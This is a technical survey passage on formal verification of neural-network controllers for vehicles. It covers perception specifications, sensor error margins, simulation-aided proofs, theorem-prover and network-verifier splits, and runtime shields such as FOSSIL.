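Faster tools alone would not make closed-loop proofs possible for controllers that use camera images. A closed-loop proof needs a model that determines the controller's next input. The equations of motion are enough if the inputs are distance and speed, but if the inputs are images, the model must also describe what the camera will record from every position and in every light. Tran, Xiang and Johnson thought it unreasonable to expect such a formal model. They wrote that engineers would at best have realistic simulators, image generators and recorded data. A proof about recorded images covers only the network, not the closed loop.

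### No agreed specification for perception

Seshia and colleagues published the first version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. They start from the fact that formal verification needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. An engineer can write down all three for the braking car, but not for a car that has to recognise pedestrians in city traffic. They identify five challenges and propose a response to each:

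1. Modelling the environment. Nobody can list every relevant variable in rush-hour traffic, let alone every way that people might behave. If the model allows any behaviour, the tool reports too many failures that would never occur in reality. They propose working out the assumptions under which the car is safe and having the car monitor those assumptions as it drives.
2. Specifying the task. Besides placing the requirement on the whole vehicle instead of the pedestrian detector, they propose using algorithms to infer an approximate specification for the network from examples of its behaviour.
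3. Modelling a system that learns. A network has thousands of parameters or more, and further training can change it after verification. They propose replacing it with a simpler abstraction that includes its uncertainty, and using learning methods that explain their predictions.
4. Building suitable algorithms. Most verification tools answer yes or no, while learning systems also need numerical measures and realistic training data. They propose randomised methods that generate inputs which obey fixed rules, resemble real data and are sufficiently varied. Scenic and VerifAI later put some of these ideas into practice.
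5. Designing the system to be correct from the start. They propose training networks on counterexamples from a falsification tool, and combining proofs at design time with a fallback during operation, as in the Simplex architecture. For autonomous driving, they expected correctness by design alone to be difficult, if not impossible.

Specifying the whole vehicle works well for falsification, which only has to score finished runs. The requirement that the braking car stay 5 m from the obstacle doesn't involve images, but if a camera measures the gap, a proof also needs a specification for perception, such as "the estimate is always within 1 m of the true gap". Checking that specification requires knowing which images can occur at each gap, so the second challenge depends on the first. Tran, Xiang and Johnson made a similar point in 2020, that requirements for a whole system are fairly easy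 to state but it is hard to work out what they imply for its perception component.

Network verifiers can prove that a network is robust to small changes in an image, but this is not enough, because a useless network that outputs "no obstacle" for every image is also robust. Fulton and colleagues argue that most of the important properties concern several images over time. For example, an object should not cease to exist when something hides it, and it should move in a physically plausible way. The tools of 2020 were poorly suited to such properties. Tools for cyber-physical systems could reason about time but typically used models with 10 to 15 differential equations, while tools for image networks could handle many inputs but ignored the order of the images.

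In 2026, Farrell and colleagues still call for new languages for specifying perception. They suggest that such specifications may have to be probabilistic, because a vision system will sometimes be wrong, and that they may hold only for data similar to the training data.

### Errors in the model and the measurements

If the radar overstates the gap by 1 m, the shielded braking car stops with a gap of 4 m instead of 5 m. The proof about the shield is still correct, and each braking command is correct for the measured gap.

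If engineers know that the distance error never exceeds 1 m, they can set the shield to keep a measured gap of 6 m. An error in the speed can require a larger margin. Under full braking, the car travels 30 m from a speed of 18 m/s and 33 m from 19 m/s, so understating the speed by 1 m/s uses up 3 m of the margin. If a camera network misses the obstacle, no reasonable margin is enough.

Fulton and colleagues describe three assumptions behind typical proofs about cyber-physical systems:

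- The system knows the relevant state of the world, such as the positions of all obstacles, at least within a known error.
- The designer has a complete model of what the vehicle and all other agents might do.
- The equations of motion are accurate enough to predict the effects of those actions.

For the braking car, these assumptions are that the measured gap is correct, that the obstacle stays still and that the brakes deliver 8 m/s². The verified racing car crashed because shiny surfaces deflected its laser, which violated the first assumption. In the test-track study, an assumption like the third was wrong, since the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one.

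### Simulating before proving

Starting with quick simulations can reduce the computation needed for a proof. Sherlock does this when it computes the range of a network's outputs. To find the largest output, it first follows the network's slope uphill from some input until it reaches a local maximum. An integer solver then checks whether any input gives a larger output. If none does, the maximum is proved. Otherwise, the search continues from the better input. Tran, Xiang and Johnson give this as the main reason the method needs less computation than using the solver to find the maximum directly. Tuncali and colleagues also began their certificate search with simulations, which they used to find a candidate formula for dReal to check.

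Simulations can also be part of a proof. A method by Xiang and colleagues divides the input set into cells, evaluates the network at one point in each, and computes how much the output can vary within the cell. For the braking car, one such cell covers gaps of 21 to 24 m and speeds of 8 to 11 m/s. At its centre, 22.5 m and 9.5 m/s, the network brakes at 7.75 m/s². The braking changes by at most 0.5 m/s² for each metre of gap and 2 m/s² for each metre per second of speed. Every point in the cell is within 1.5 m and 1.5 m/s of the centre, so the braking differs from the central value by at most 0.75 + 3 = 3.75 m/s² and is at least 4 m/s² throughout the cell. Reluplex needed a case split to prove this property, while this method needs one evaluation and the bounds on how much the braking can change.

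This method works with any common activation function, and later versions use simulations to avoid unnecessary cells. But the bounds get looser with each layer, and the number of cells needed to cover an input set evenly grows with the number of inputs. Such methods reduce the computation needed for proofs about small controllers, but they still can't handle controllers that take camera images as input.

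### Dividing a proof between the loop and the network

A theorem prover can show that a closed loop is safe with any controller that satisfies a certain condition, and a network verifier can then check whether the actual network satisfies it. The proof therefore doesn't have to follow the network step by step.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, give a small example of a car in a crosswind. The road extends 3 m to either side of its centre line. At each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the car's position sensor is off by at most 0.25 m. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways speed. It has to satisfy

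|c + 2x − y| < 1.25

for all readings within 3.25 m of the centre. Substituting this into the equations of motion shows that the car's next position is the sum of four terms: the change in the wind, minus twice the current sensor error, the previous sensor error, and c + 2x − y. The car is therefore less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 m from the centre. The same argument applies at the next step, so the car stays on the road for ever.

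The proof has no margin, so if the sensor can be off by 0.5 m, the sum rises to 3.75 m and the proof fails. The example extends a check of the network to unlimited time, but it still depends on knowing how far off the sensor can be.

Combining the two parts is also difficult in practice because the theorem prover uses metres, while the network's inputs are scaled to between 0 and 1. Engineers usually write the condition separately for the training program, the network verifier and the theorem prover, without proving that the versions agree. The Vehicle tool translates a single specification into all three versions.

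Prebet and colleagues used the same division for their highway car. With the theorem prover KeYmaera X, they proved that the car never hits the one ahead if each action leaves it enough room to stop. They calculated this room by assuming that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, that the controlled car's brakes are at their weakest, and that the controlled car may have to wait a full control cycle before reacting. From this proof, they derived a condition on the network's inputs and outputs.

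The corresponding condition for the braking car is that whenever B is at most zero, the network's command must keep B at most zero for the next second. A verifier could find a counterexample without simulating a run. One is a gap of 8 m and a speed of 2 m/s, where the car has to brake at 1 m/s² or more but the network doesn't brake at all.

Neither of the two highway networks satisfied the condition. The verifier returned all the input regions that violated it, and the team then started simulations from inputs in those regions.

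| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with violations | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, car ahead makes an emergency stop | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 randomly started runs, car ahead makes an emergency stop | 996 | 0 |

Cars in the standard simulator rarely brake hard, so the first network had little chance to learn how to respond. Prebet and colleagues added emergency stops to the second network's training. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons and assumed brakes of constant strength, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

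The retrained network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, which limits its crash rate to about 0.3% for starts drawn in the same way, but the team used the verifier to find thousands of crashes that this test had missed. A few were partly due to the simulator's coarse time steps. In 221 cases, the car crashed even if it braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. With finer steps, full braking prevented the crash, but the car still crashed under the network's control in almost all of these cases.

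The same condition can serve as a shield that chooses the network's best safe action. Either this shield or a monitor that switched to a fallback reduced the first network's crashes in the emergency-stop test from 996 to none. Justified speculative control, the method behind the shield, is meant to check first that the surroundings match the model. The simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have disabled the shield in most situations, so the team relaxed the check.

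This approach can prove that a network is safe in the model for unlimited time, and it finds counterexamples that random testing may miss when a network fails the check. But the controllers are still small, and the proof assumes the cars' positions and speeds are known.

### A shield for a system that sees only images

Fulton and colleagues tried to remove that last assumption. They use the example of a car approaching a stop sign. If the car brakes at b, accelerates at A and chooses a new action at least every ε seconds, it may accelerate at speed v only when its distance D to the sign satisfies

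2bD ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

For b = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s², ε = 0.1 s and v = 10 m/s, the formula allows the car to accelerate only if the sign is at least 7.5 m away. The formula is correct, but a real car has to find the sign in a camera image. If the system overestimates the distance by 2 m, the car may accelerate when the sign is only 5.5 m away, although it needs 6.25 m to stop even if it brakes at once.

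The FOSSIL system extracts the positions of dangerous objects from images by template matching, which compares parts of the image with stored pictures of each object. A monitor uses these positions to block unsafe actions. The learning network still receives the whole image, so it can pursue goals that the safety model leaves out. In the Atari game Road Runner, for instance, the safety model includes the car and coyote that the bird has to avoid, but not the seed it has to collect.

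Penalising the learner for proposing unsafe actions lowered its performance and did not make it avoid danger. This result is closer to what Könighofer and colleagues found with penalties than to what Phan and colleagues found. A second version, FOSSIL⁺, was given only the set of actions it could take and learned their effects by itself. The resulting safety constraints were far better than those based on the original assumptions about motion, although Fulton and colleagues call these experiments exploratory.

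FOSSIL only partly solves the problem of using shields with camera images. It reduces perception to finding a few objects by template matching, but nobody has verified the matching, and a missed object leaves the monitor with the wrong state. Template matching is also much easier in an Atari game, where an object looks nearly the same each time, than on a road.

### Adding up different kinds of evidence

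Engineers can also keep the methods separate and use the results of each to correct the others. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which a robot hands table legs to a person and should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. The researchers used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and revised the models or requirements for one method when another produced unexpected results. This approach directly addresses errors in the model, but it requires a physical system to experiment on.

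Engineers can check each component of a larger system with a different method. Each check relies on assumptions about the component's inputs and provides guarantees about its outputs, and one component's guarantees have to match the next one's assumptions. Farrell and colleagues say that how to combine the results is still an open question. Engineers may not be sure that two methods have checked the same property, and there is no agreed way to calculate overall confidence from a proof of one component and successful tests of another.

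*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a similar division for systems that use foundation models, which are large networks trained for many tasks. It recommends concentrating proofs on the interfaces between components and on components that have an explicit specification and a reliable way to check it. One of its examples of a closed-loop proof is an emergency braking system verified with star sets, the kind of problem Tran and colleagues worked on in 2019.
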